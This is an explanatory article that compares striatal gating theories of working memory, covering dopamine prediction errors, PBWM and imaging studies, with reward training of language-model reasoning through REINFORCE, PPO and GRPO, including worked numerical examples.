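# Reward-trained thinking in the brain and in language models: where the comparison between striatal gating and reinforcement learning on chains of thought breaks down

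## What does it mean to train a thought with reward?

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a reward (a score for how well things went), and becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a high score. Animal trainers use the same principle with food as the reward, and engineers use it to teach programs to play games. The reward usually strengthens an outward act, such as a lever press or a chess move.

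Two fields have extended the principle to the steps that come before an action. One theory in neuroscience holds that the brain learns which contents to admit into short-term memory much as it learns which movements to make, using similar circuits. Companies train language models by rewarding correct answers, which makes the written reasoning that led to those answers more likely. The two processes look similar, but whether a finding about the brain can be used to predict how language models behave depends on how each system works in detail.

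### Working memory and the basal ganglia

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep active and use over seconds, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Neuroscientists widely assume that the prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain's outer layer, helps to hold and update this information. It is much less clear how the prefrontal cortex learns what is worth holding in a new task, and the theory tries to explain this.

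The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep below the cortex that help select actions. Their main input is the striatum, which receives signals from most of the cortex. Their output goes down to the centres that control movement and, through a relay called the thalamus, back up to the frontal cortex. The output neurons fire constantly, which inhibits their targets. When certain neurons in the striatum silence the output neurons, the inhibition lifts and any activity already present at the target can proceed. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter of the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, compares this to a green traffic light, which lets traffic through but doesn't create it.

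The theory calls this release of contents or movements a gate, which is a simplification. The same chapter argues that, at least for movement, the basal ganglia turn many signals up and down in parallel rather than picking a single winner, whereas models of working memory usually treat the gate as open or shut.

Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, widely but most heavily in the striatum. Short bursts and dips in its release change the strength of connections there, so the striatum opens the gate more readily in some situations and less in others.

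### Tokens, context and chains of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes in the context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks in which a mechanism called attention lets the computation at each position use information from earlier positions. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The network is called the base model at this stage, before any training by reward.

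A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, gives the standard example. Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each; how many does he have? A prompt can show the model this question with only the answer, 11, or with the steps as well (two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven). Models shown the steps write their own steps for new problems, and they solve considerably more of those problems than models shown only the answer. The work that Lombrozo reviews explains this partly by the training text, which rarely puts a question next to its distant conclusion but often contains the short links between them, so several short inferences are more accurate than one long one.

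Prompting of this kind leaves the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) as they were. Training with reward changes them.

### The reward prediction error

Reward does not always produce learning. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. An experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows as before. The rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already fully predicted the food. Results like this led theorists to think that learning depends on the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets.

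Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, tied that gap to dopamine, using a formula from computer science:

δ = r + γ V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives at this step. V(now) is the total future reward the learner expected from this moment on, and V(next) is what it expects from the next moment on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ (delta), is the reward prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than expected, negative when worse, and zero when they go as expected.

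In a simple example, a monkey has learned that a drop of juice follows a light. The juice is worth 1 and is due one step after the light, and γ is 0.9. After training, V is 0.9 when the light comes on and 1 when the juice is due. Before the light, V is about 0 because the monkey cannot tell when the light will come. When the light comes on, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, which is positive even though no juice has arrived yet. One step later, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if the juice arrives and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't.

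Dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. In experiments described by Schultz and colleagues, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its resting rate at exactly the time the juice should have come. That was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between signaled the moment, so the brain must have kept track of when the reward was due. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, when a reward is late, firing dips at the expected time and rises when the reward comes.

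Individual dopamine neurons don't all clearly follow the formula. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that, of 44 dopamine neurons in a control group of rats, 13 changed their firing significantly in response to unexpected rewards, and only 7 did when an expected reward failed to come. As a group, the neurons still shifted in the predicted direction both times.

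### Actor and critic

In one common design, a part of the system called the critic learns the V used in the formula, and another part, called the actor, chooses what to do. After each choice, the system computes δ from the reward and the critic's two estimates. A positive δ raises the critic's estimate V(now) and makes the actor's latest choice more likely, and a negative δ has the opposite effects.

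A critic speeds up learning. If the food in a maze is twenty turns away, a learner without a critic has to reach the end before it can tell whether the first turn was good. Once a critic has learned that a corridor usually leads to food, turning into that corridor immediately produces a positive error.

Many neuroscientists place the actor for movement in the upper, outer part of the striatum and think the dopamine system is the critic, or at least carries the critic's signal.

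### Counting a thought as an action

One of the actor's choices can be internal. Suppose a person sees a red or a green lamp, looks at a blank wall for five seconds, and then has to press left for red or right for green. Storing the colour earns no reward in itself, but a person who has stored it will press the correct button more often. Positive prediction errors therefore tend to follow storing, and negative ones tend to follow a failure to store. The rule that strengthens a button press also strengthens storing, because the formula doesn't require an action to involve movement.

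Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, define thinking in general terms as actions that neither earn reward nor change the outside world, but that lead the agent to act in ways that earn more reward later. In their mathematical model, an agent has a thought state as well as a situation in the world. At each step it either acts on the world or changes its thought state, and changing its thought state always earns zero reward.

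In this model, the best possible agent never thinks, because every thought delays the reward and delayed reward counts for less. Whatever it would do after thinking, it would do better to do at once. Thinking helps only while the agent is imperfect, and only if it already behaves better in the thought state it would move to. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.5 if it acts now and 0.8 if it acts after one thought. With γ at 0.9, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so reward reinforces thinking. Once the agent has learned to get 0.8 directly, reward reinforces skipping the thought, since 0.8 is more than 0.72.

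Hanna and Corrado show this happening in a corridor of ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Their agent has two thought states. At first, it walks away from the goal in one state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch to the useful state before walking. After four rounds, it no longer switches when near the goal, and after ten, it walks straight to the goal from every square without thinking.

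The proof allows the agent to learn the right action for every situation separately. This is feasible with ten squares but not for all of mathematics, so the proof gives no reason to expect language models to stop thinking. It also assumes that the environment does not change while the agent thinks and that no reward is negative. If there were penalties, an agent might keep thinking just to delay one.

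### From gating to reasoning models

The idea that thoughts are a kind of action predates both fields' current versions of it. Hanna and Corrado trace it to Harry Klopf, who in 1982 described single neurons as seeking reward, and to Marvin Minsky's 1986 picture of the mind as a society of simple agents. The first models to connect working memory with dopamine had a single memory, and a burst of dopamine opened its gate directly, so any pleasant surprise replaced everything in it.

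In 2001 Michael Frank, Bryan Loughry and Randall O'Reilly proposed a more selective gate, in which separate loops between the striatum and the prefrontal cortex update separate parts of working memory. They suggested that the basal ganglia let contents into working memory the same way they release movements. Much of the evidence is anatomical, since the circuits that link the basal ganglia to the prefrontal cortex closely resemble those that link them to the motor areas. Later models, especially PBWM (prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia working memory), added a detailed account of how dopamine could train the gate.

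In *Learning to use Working Memory in Partially Observable Environments through Dopaminergic Reinforcement* (2008), Todd, Niv and Cohen reduced the theory to its basic mechanism, in which updating memory is "but another cortical action". Their simulated learner has a critic, an actor for movements and one further actor for each memory slot. At every step, each memory actor either keeps its slot's contents or replaces them with whatever the learner currently observes. A single prediction error trains the critic and all the actors. In *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* (2013), Herd, Krueger and colleagues extended the idea from memory to multistep problem solving. They suggest that the cortex generates candidates for the next mental step, and that the basal ganglia let each one through or hold it back depending on how well similar steps have worked before. They call their models preliminary,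 and the models show only that such a system could learn, not that people learn this way.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers began rewarding language models for chains of thought that ended in correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) then introduced o1, a model trained this way at large scale, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. On a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Reward training does not explain the whole gap, because o1 also spent longer on each problem, and OpenAI found that extra thinking time raised its scores.

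Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, summarizes the training as a loop: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the weights towards the correct ones, and repeat. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 might list them, add them one at a time and finish with 77. A short program compares the final number with the known answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program ignores the steps in between, but they are part of the same response, so when the answer is correct, the adjustment makes them more likely too.

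The two lines of work share some mathematics. Todd and colleagues built their learner on REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method. Such methods change a system's weights so that choices followed by better results become more likely. The algorithms that train reasoning models belong to the same family. The two lines also share a precursor, a program by Leonid Peshkin, Nicolas Meuleau and Leslie Kaelbling that could choose to write notes to an external memory. Todd and colleagues made that memory internal. Hanna and Corrado cite the program as a forerunner of their own model but distinguish its notes, which preserved details of the past, from their model's thoughts, which change what the agent is disposed to do next.

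A stripe is a cluster of prefrontal neurons that the gating theory treats as one memory slot, which can be updated separately from the others.

| In the brain, according to the gating theory | Supposed counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Stripe: holds one item in working memory | A stretch of the context that holds an intermediate result |
| Gate: controls what enters memory and when it is used | The choice of the next token, which adds to the context, and attention, which draws on it |
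| Dopamine signal: reports whether things went better or worse than expected | The advantage: how much better or worse a response scored than a baseline |
| Critic: learns how much reward to expect | The source of that baseline: a second network that predicts reward, or the average score of several responses to the same question |
| Cortical proposal: offers candidates for the next mental step | The probabilities that the model, starting from its base training, gives to possible next tokens |

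## How might the brain learn what to hold in mind, and how strong is the evidence?

Working memory has to take in new information quickly while protecting what it already holds from whatever the person sees or hears next. These demands conflict, because connections that make a group of neurons quick to update also make it easy to disturb. PBWM addresses the conflict with a gate, which lets the same neurons be open to change at one moment and closed to it the next. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006) built their account of the model around this idea in *Banishing the Homunculus*. The homunculus is the little man inside the head who would otherwise have to work the gate, and they wanted to replace him with circuits that learn.

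### How a stripe updates

The neurons in a stripe hold an item by exciting one another, so they stay active after the item has disappeared from view. Once they are active, NMDA receptors (channels on the cell surface that let current in) tend to keep them active, and inhibition keeps their inactive neighbours quiet. This part of the theory has direct support from an experiment in monkeys, described in a later review by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*. A drug that blocked NMDA receptors in one layer of the prefrontal cortex stopped the lasting activity and made the animals worse at remembering locations. A drug that blocked a different common receptor did not stop the activity.

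The gate is part of a loop that runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia and the thalamus and back to the stripe. At rest, the output neurons of the basal ganglia inhibit the patch of thalamus that serves the stripe. Two populations of cells in the striatum can change this:

- Go cells form the direct pathway. They inhibit the output neurons, which frees the thalamus. The thalamus and the stripe then excite each other, and this flips the stripe's switch, so that it drops its old contents and takes on whatever the senses are supplying.
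- NoGo cells form the indirect pathway. They inhibit a structure in between, the external segment of the globus pallidus, which normally restrains the output neurons. Without that restraint the output neurons fire harder, and the gate stays shut.

*Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* shows how to work out each pathway's effect on the thalamus by counting the inhibitory connections from the striatum. The direct pathway has two, so its net effect is to release the thalamus from inhibition, while the indirect pathway has three, so its net effect is to inhibit it. Go and NoGo cells for the same stripe compete, and the stripe updates only if Go wins. The subthalamic nucleus acts as a general brake by exciting the output neurons that inhibit the thalamus.

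Each stripe has its own loop, so one item can change while another stays the same. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* (Helie, Chakravarthy and Moustafa, 2013) reports that between 5,000 and 10,000 cortical neurons converge on a single striatal cell. A Go cell could therefore respond to a specific combination, such as a particular letter appearing on the screen while another stripe holds a particular instruction.

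### Letting things in and letting them out

The gate described so far is an input gate, which controls what enters memory. PBWM also has output gates, which control when a stored item affects anything else. Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014), in *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, describe an item behind a closed output gate as maintained but inert. The person still has it in mind, but it doesn't influence what they attend to or do.

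Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, use a task that needs both input and output gating. A participant keeps one letter and one symbol in mind, say O and %. An X then appears in a red frame. The participant has to say whether X matches the stored letter, and the red frame means that X should also replace that letter in memory. In the model, an output gate releases O for the comparison, while % stays in memory without affecting the response. A response gate releases the answer "different". An input gate opens only for the letter stripe, which now holds X, while the symbol stripe keeps %. If the frame were blue, the participant would make the same comparison but keep O and % in memory.

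### How reward trains a single gate

Storing something usually pays off only later, and this makes gates hard to train. Hazy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task known as 1-2-AX. Letters and digits appear one at a time, and the participant presses a button for each. If the last digit was a 1, the target is an A followed immediately by an X. If it was a 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. Targets get the right button and everything else gets the left. Other items, such as C or 3, are distractors. A short stretch might go like this:

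| On screen | What the gates should do | Task stripe | Letter stripe | Correct button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the task stripe's input gate | 1 | empty | left |
| C | Keep both input gates shut | 1 | empty | left |
| A | Open the letter stripe's input gate | 1 | A | left |
| X | Release 1 and A through the output gates | 1 | A | right |
| 2 | Open the task stripe's input gate | 2 | empty | left |
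| A | Open the letter stripe's input gate | 2 | A | left |
| X | Release 2 and A through the output gates | 2 | A | left |

(After each X the letter stripe also has to drop its letter, or a second X would look like another target.)

The two X's require different buttons, and only the digit in the task stripe distinguishes them. A learner that always pressed left would be correct six times out of seven here, so it would learn nothing about memory from most rewards in this task. The useful surprises come at the rare targets.

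Suppose that, early in training, Go cells happen to fire for the task stripe at 1 and for the letter stripe at A. At X the learner presses right, gets an unexpected reward, and dopamine rises across the whole striatum. The signal carries no address. It can still train particular gates, because a synapse that has just helped to drive a gating decision keeps a temporary chemical mark, which modelers call an eligibility trace, and dopamine changes only the synapses that carry one. For a synapse onto a Go cell, the rule is roughly

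Δw = η × δ × e

where Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η (eta) is a small number that sets the speed of learning, δ is the reward prediction error and e is the synapse's eligibility. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.5, a synapse with an eligibility of 0.8 gains 0.04, and one that took no part gains nothing. For NoGo cells the sign is reversed. In the example, reward strengthens the link from seeing 1 to opening the task stripe and the link from seeing A to opening the letter stripe. If the learner had let C overwrite the 1 and then pressed the wrong button, the dip in dopamine would have weakened the link from C to opening.

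Eligibility narrows down which storage decisions could have led to the reward, but it doesn't identify which one did. If another stripe had stored the colour of the screen at the same moment, the reward would have strengthened the tendency to store that too. Useful and useless storage can be separated only over many trials, because useless storage comes before failures about as often as before successes.

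Traces also fade, and a 1 may appear many items before the X that makes it matter. PBWM handles this delay with its critic, PVLV (primary value, learned value). The standard formula for δ passes value backwards through every step between a signal and its reward, so unpredictable events in between can interrupt the process. PVLV replaces that formula with two systems. The primary value system learns how much reward to expect when reward is due. The learned value system learns which signals, including the contents of the stripes, tend to accompany reward, and it causes a burst of dopamine when one of them appears. Because the task stripe is still holding 1 when the reward arrives, the learned value system can link the two directly. After that, storing 1 produces a burst immediately, while the synapses that opened the gate are still eligible.

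Simulations show that this can work. PBWM has learned 1-2-AX and can reproduce behaviour on standard laboratory tasks, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank describe another test, in which a network has to store two items separately and recall either one on demand, in an unpredictable order and with distractors in between. PBWM learned to put each item in its own stripe, and models without selective gates cannot solve the task. The brain must solve problems like this too, though not necessarily with the striatum.

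### Lesions, patients and drugs

Damage and drugs offer the most direct way to test the striatum's role in working memory. *The active construction of the visual world* reports that removing the caudate, a main part of the striatum, can impair animals on tasks that require them to remember something over a delay. It also reports that people whose striatum has a greater capacity to make dopamine tend to have longer memory spans, and that practice at updating seems to increase dopamine release there. These results are strong evidence that the striatum contributes to working memory, but they don't show that it does so by gating. Helie and colleagues describe a rival model, COVIS, in which the basal ganglia help to keep contents active as well as to switch between rules. Caudate damage would impair memory under that model too.

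Evidence from Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons, is mixed. *Dopamine affects short-term memory corruption over time in Parkinson's disease*, an experimental paper that also reviews earlier studies, reports that dopamine medication improved patients' working memory in some studies, worsened it in others and made no difference in the rest. The disease also damages the serotonin, acetylcholine and noradrenaline systems, so a memory deficit in patients may have little to do with dopamine.

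One finding seems especially hard to reconcile with the theory that the striatum helps to keep irrelevant things out of memory, which predicts that patients short of dopamine should be easily distracted. *Dissociating Distractor-Filtering at Encoding and During Maintenance* cites a study in which patients off their medication resisted distraction unusually well but did badly when repeating a list backwards. Similarly, healthy people given sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, were better at ignoring distractors but worse at switching tasks. There are two possible explanations, both proposed after the results were known. The paper suggests that the striatal gate may act only while items are first entering memory, whereas both studies presented the distractors while people were already holding the items. Alternatively, the gate may have opened less readily, which would block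 wanted and unwanted updates alike.

In *Baseline-dependent effect of dopamine's precursor L-tyrosine on working memory gating* (Jongkees, 2020), people took tyrosine, from which the body makes dopamine. Tyrosine affected their gating but not their updating, and the effect depended on each person's baseline. This fits a role for dopamine in opening the gate. But tyrosine does not go only to the striatum, and dopamine also acts directly on the prefrontal cortex, where some theories place the control of memory.

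### What scans and recordings add

The best-known imaging result comes from McNab and Klingberg's *Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia control access to working memory* (2008). Activity in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia came before people filtered out irrelevant items. Activity in the globus pallidus in particular predicted how far people stored only what they needed, and the activity also correlated with differences in memory capacity. The theory predicts this order of events. The location is weaker evidence, because the globus pallidus contains both a station on the NoGo route and some of the output neurons, so more activity there could mean several things. McNab and Klingberg also place the stored items in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain than PBWM's stripes.

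Chatham and colleagues studied output gates. Their 22 participants saw a letter, a symbol and a number in sequence, and the number indicated whether the letter, the symbol or both would matter. People could store only the relevant item when the number came first, but when it came last they had to store both and then select one, so they relied on the output gate. In those trials, an area of the prefrontal cortex was more active, and its activity rose and fell more closely with that of the caudate, but average activity in the caudate didn't rise.

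The study then compared the scans with people's response times. A gate should delay some responses a great deal and others not at all, so the slowest responses should be especially slow. People with more caudate activity showed less of this extra slowing (a correlation of about −0.5), while those with more activity in the prefrontal area responded faster overall. Oddly, people with stronger coupling between the two areas showed more of the extra slowing. With 22 people, correlations of this size are rather uncertain, and the theory didn't clearly require this combination of results.

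To explain the flat average, Chatham and colleagues suggest that the scanner signal may depend on the balance of Go and NoGo cells that a task recruits. This would also explain why earlier studies found striatal activity inconsistently. They may well be right, in which case an inactive striatum in a scan is weak evidence against gating, and an active one is weaker evidence for gating than it seems.

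Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank recorded electrical activity at the scalp, which gives much better timing. In the letter-and-symbol task, their 30 participants slowed down whenever an input, output or response gate had to change what it was doing from one trial to the next, though the slowing was least clear for response gates. Two changes at once caused a shorter delay than the sum of the delays from each alone, as expected if the gates work partly in parallel. The electrical signatures of the three gates also appeared one after another, with some overlap. These results fit PBWM well. But scalp electrodes mostly pick up activity in the cortex, and researchers who think of working memory as a kind of attention also predict that switching between stored items takes time.

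### Two scans that disagree

The sharpest dispute concerns a simpler version of this task, the reference-back. On each trial an X or an O appears in a red or blue frame, and the participant says whether it matches the letter in the previous red frame. The participant therefore has to store each letter that appears in a red frame and keep the letters in blue frames out of memory. Researchers try to isolate the separate parts of updating by subtracting brain activity in one kind of trial from activity in another.

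In 2020 Nir-Cohen and colleagues scanned people doing this task with faces in place of letters. According to the summary in *Decomposing working memory subprocesses with the reference-back paradigm*, the basal ganglia were more active when the gate opened and when people replaced one item with another. Trutti, Sjoerds and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, repeated the study with 37 participants, a stronger magnet and scan settings chosen for structures deep in the brain. They reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 against activity means that the data are five times as probable with no striatal response as with one. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then be about 83% sure that the striatum doesn't respond.

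| Comparison | What the researchers subtract | Basal ganglia in the 2020 study | Striatum in Trutti and colleagues (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate opening | Red after blue, minus red after red | active | 5.1 and 5.4 against activity |
| Gate closing | Blue after red, minus blue after blue | not active | 1.6 against, 1.2 for |
| Substitution | Extra activity for "different" answers in runs of red, minus the same in runs of blue | active | 3.8 and 3.3 for activity |
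| Updating mode | Red after red, minus blue after blue | not active | 1.9 and 2.2 for activity |

The two studies' results are consistent on substitution but not on gate opening. The second result seems at first to count against PBWM, in which the striatum's only function is to open the gate.

Trutti and colleagues themselves explain why it may not be. In PBWM the gate is shut by default and opens briefly for each update. If the striatum had to open it for every red frame, it would do so whether the previous frame was blue or red. Subtracting one kind of trial from the other would then remove the activity the researchers were looking for. Also, on half of the trials counted as gate opening, the letter is already in memory, so there is nothing new to let in. The comparison may mostly measure the effort of noticing that the rule has changed. Substitution, where a new letter replaces an old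 one, is closer to gating in PBWM, and the striatum did respond to it.

This reply follows from the model's logic, but if the gate-opening comparison can't detect the gate, then the positive result from 2020 can't count in PBWM's favour either, although it often has. That leaves substitution, where the evidence for activity is a little weaker than the evidence against it at gate opening. People were also slower on substitution trials, by about an eighth of a second after the subtraction, so part of the signal may reflect extra effort. Trutti and colleagues also caution that they ran fewer trials than earlier studies and that they averaged over the whole striatum, which could hide a small active patch.

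Another study avoids some of these problems. Nir-Cohen, Egner and Kessler (2023), in *The Neural Correlates of Updating and Gating in Procedural Working Memory*, scanned 43 people while they updated task goals in memory. Earlier studies had used items such as letters and pictures. As Trutti and colleagues describe the results, the gate opened only when the task in memory had to change, and activity then rose in the basal ganglia, thalamus and midbrain.

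The standard reference-back may also be a poor test of selective gating, because it involves one item at a time. Kessler and Verschooren (2025), in *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, argue that a single item enters memory automatically when a person attends to it, and that a gate becomes necessary only when memory has to keep track of which item belongs where. They cite an experiment in which people simply identified each letter. Having to store the letter made responses faster when people had one letter to remember, but slower when they had two, each tied to its own side of the screen. On this view, the version of the reference-back with a letter and a symbol is a better test.

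Kessler and Verschooren also raise a problem for the default-shut gate. When trials follow each other quickly, people often find it harder to close the gate than to open it, even though returning to a default should be easy. In one earlier experiment with about a second between trials, closing the gate slowed people by 189 milliseconds and opening it by 106. The difference disappears with gaps of several seconds. Kessler and Verschooren attribute the extra delay to removing information that entered automatically. That would be consistent with a default-shut gate only if some information can bypass it.

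The evidence that the basal ganglia help to change what working memory holds is fairly good, but the evidence that reward teaches them to do it is weaker, because the people in these scanning experiments already knew the rules. However, Chatham and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gating model fitted both the behaviour and the brain scans of people learning layered rules by trial and error.

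### All-or-none or graded?

O'Reilly's own textbook, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, revises the gating account by treating the control of movement as graded and parallel, with structures further down making the final selection. Part of the evidence is that Go and NoGo cells for the same action are usually active together, whereas a simple switch would have one on and the other off. Recordings from the output neurons also show graded activity that follows particular muscles.

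An older argument for all-or-none selection was that the basal ganglia form a funnel, with about 2.8 million neurons in the striatum of each hemisphere and only about 30,000 at the output. The textbook argues that 30,000 neurons are still plenty for roughly 600 muscles. It also notes that destroying the basal ganglia altogether disturbs the control of ongoing movement more than its initiation. The trouble Parkinson's patients have starting movements, which looks like a failure to select, may therefore come from too much NoGo relative to Go.

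It is less clear what this means for memory. A graded push can still have an all-or-none result if it acts on something that behaves like a switch, as the neurons in a stripe supposedly do. The textbook makes a different change here, describing the thalamus's gating effect on the cortex as very broad and using it to explain how a goal spread over several prefrontal regions is locked in. This is quite different from a separate gate for every item, and the broader the gating, the less stripe-by-stripe eligibility can explain.

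In their later review, Hazy and colleagues leave open how large the gated unit is, which could range from a single neuron to the whole prefrontal cortex, and whether a gate opens for an instant or stays open for as long as the item is in memory. Trutti and colleagues found strong evidence of activity in parts of the basal ganglia during runs of red frames, including a Bayes factor of 90 for the left external globus pallidus, and interpreted this as a lasting readiness to update. Nir-Cohen and colleagues had found no basal ganglia activity in the same comparison.

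## How is a language model trained to reason by reward?

Researchers have to infer the brain's learning rule from behaviour, scans and the effects of brain damage. They write the learning rule for language models themselves, so they know every step of it and argue mostly about which version works best.

Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks each answer and returns a score. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the team that coined the term first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But a verifier doesn't always need a known solution. To check a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, for example, it can run the function on a few inputs and return 1 if every output is right, regardless of how the model wrote the code.

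### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the training settings for R1-Zero, the first of DeepSeek's reasoning models. Each training step uses 32 questions and 16 responses to each, or 512 in all. The responses to a question differ because each token is chosen partly at random. The prompt template includes an instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another.

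The verifier then scores each final answer. R1-Zero also received some reward for using the markers correctly, but the verifier didn't check the reasoning itself. The training program compares the scores with a baseline to calculate advantages, then uses these to change the weights slightly. The next step starts from the changed model. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps.

### From a score to a change in the weights

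Training aims to raise J, the average reward. For one question, let P(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and R(y) the reward for it. Then

J = Σ P(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over every possible response. There are far too many to list, so the training program has to work from samples.

It needs the gradient of J, written ∇J. This is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast J would rise if that weight increased a little. Only P depends on the weights, so ∇J = Σ R(y) ∇P(y). The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇P(y) = P(y) ∇log P(y), and therefore

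∇J = Σ P(y) R(y) ∇log P(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses, weighted by how often the model writes each one. The program can estimate it by sampling responses and averaging R(y) ∇log P(y) over them.

A model writes one token at a time, so P(y) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and all the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If π(t) is the probability of the token at position t,

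∇log P(y) = Σ ∇log π(t)

with the sum running over the tokens in the response.

One more change makes the estimate much less noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, correct responses push the weights and wrong ones do nothing, and a correct response to an easy question counts as much as one to a hard question. Subtracting a baseline b, such as the average reward for that question, fixes this. It doesn't alter the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so Σ P(y) ∇log P(y) = Σ ∇P(y) = 0. With the advantage A = R − b, each sampled response contributes

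change in weights = α × A × Σ ∇log π(t)

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. This is a form of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

Suppose the model has written "two cans of three make" and gives the token "six" a probability of 0.3. The network's last layer produces a raw score for every token, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. If the program picks "six", the gradient of its log probability with respect to its own score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With respect to any other token's score, the gradient is minus that token's probability. A positive advantage therefore raises the score of "six" and lowers all the others, and a negative advantage does the opposite. If the model had given "six" a probability of 0.99, the gradient for its score would be only 0.01, so choices that were almost certain cause very little learning.

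The scores depend on every earlier layer, so backpropagation works backwards through the network, using the chain rule to calculate how much each weight affected the token's log probability. It reaches every trainable weight that took part in the computation, including those in the attention layers that control which earlier tokens the model draws on. The verifier supplies only a number, so backpropagation doesn't need to pass through it, and any program that returns a number can serve as the verifier.

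### PPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, was the usual algorithm for training chat models on human preferences before reasoning models appeared. It adds a critic and a limit on how far each token's probability can change.

The critic is a second network, usually about as large as the model, that predicts the reward from the response so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is r + γ V(next) − V(now), the same formula that Schultz and colleagues used for dopamine. With γ at 1, as is common for language models, a token that raises the predicted reward from 0.4 to 0.7 gets an advantage of 0.3. PPO normally combines these one-step advantages over many later tokens, and a setting called λ controls how much weight the later ones get. When λ and γ are both 1, the predictions in between cancel out and the advantage is the final reward minus V(now).

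The limit is necessary because generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates from one set. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update for each. By the later updates, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the model produced it, and maximizes the smaller of

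ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token started at 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.36. If its advantage is negative, it stops below 0.24. Other tokens can still move it further, because they share the same weights.

Clipping can keep a model from learning important but unlikely steps, as Lambert notes. A token whose probability starts at 0.001 stops contributing at 0.0012, even if it begins the step the model needed. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so a token had to become eleven times as likely before clipping took effect.

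### GRPO and a group of eight

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, keeps the clipping but drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a bad step in a response that ends correctly.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each correct response is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, here √0.1875, or about 0.43. Each correct response therefore gets 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. (This is the population standard deviation. Programs that use the sample version, which divides by seven instead of eight, get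 +1.62 and −0.54.)

| Correct out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Each correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The rarer result always gets the larger advantage. When six are correct, the two sizes swap, so each of the two failures affects the weights three times as strongly as each success.

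When all eight attempts are wrong, none is better than the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same is true when all eight are correct, much as the rat in the blocking experiment learned nothing from food it fully expected. Using recorded success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts about 66% of the time. A variant called DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more questions to replace them.

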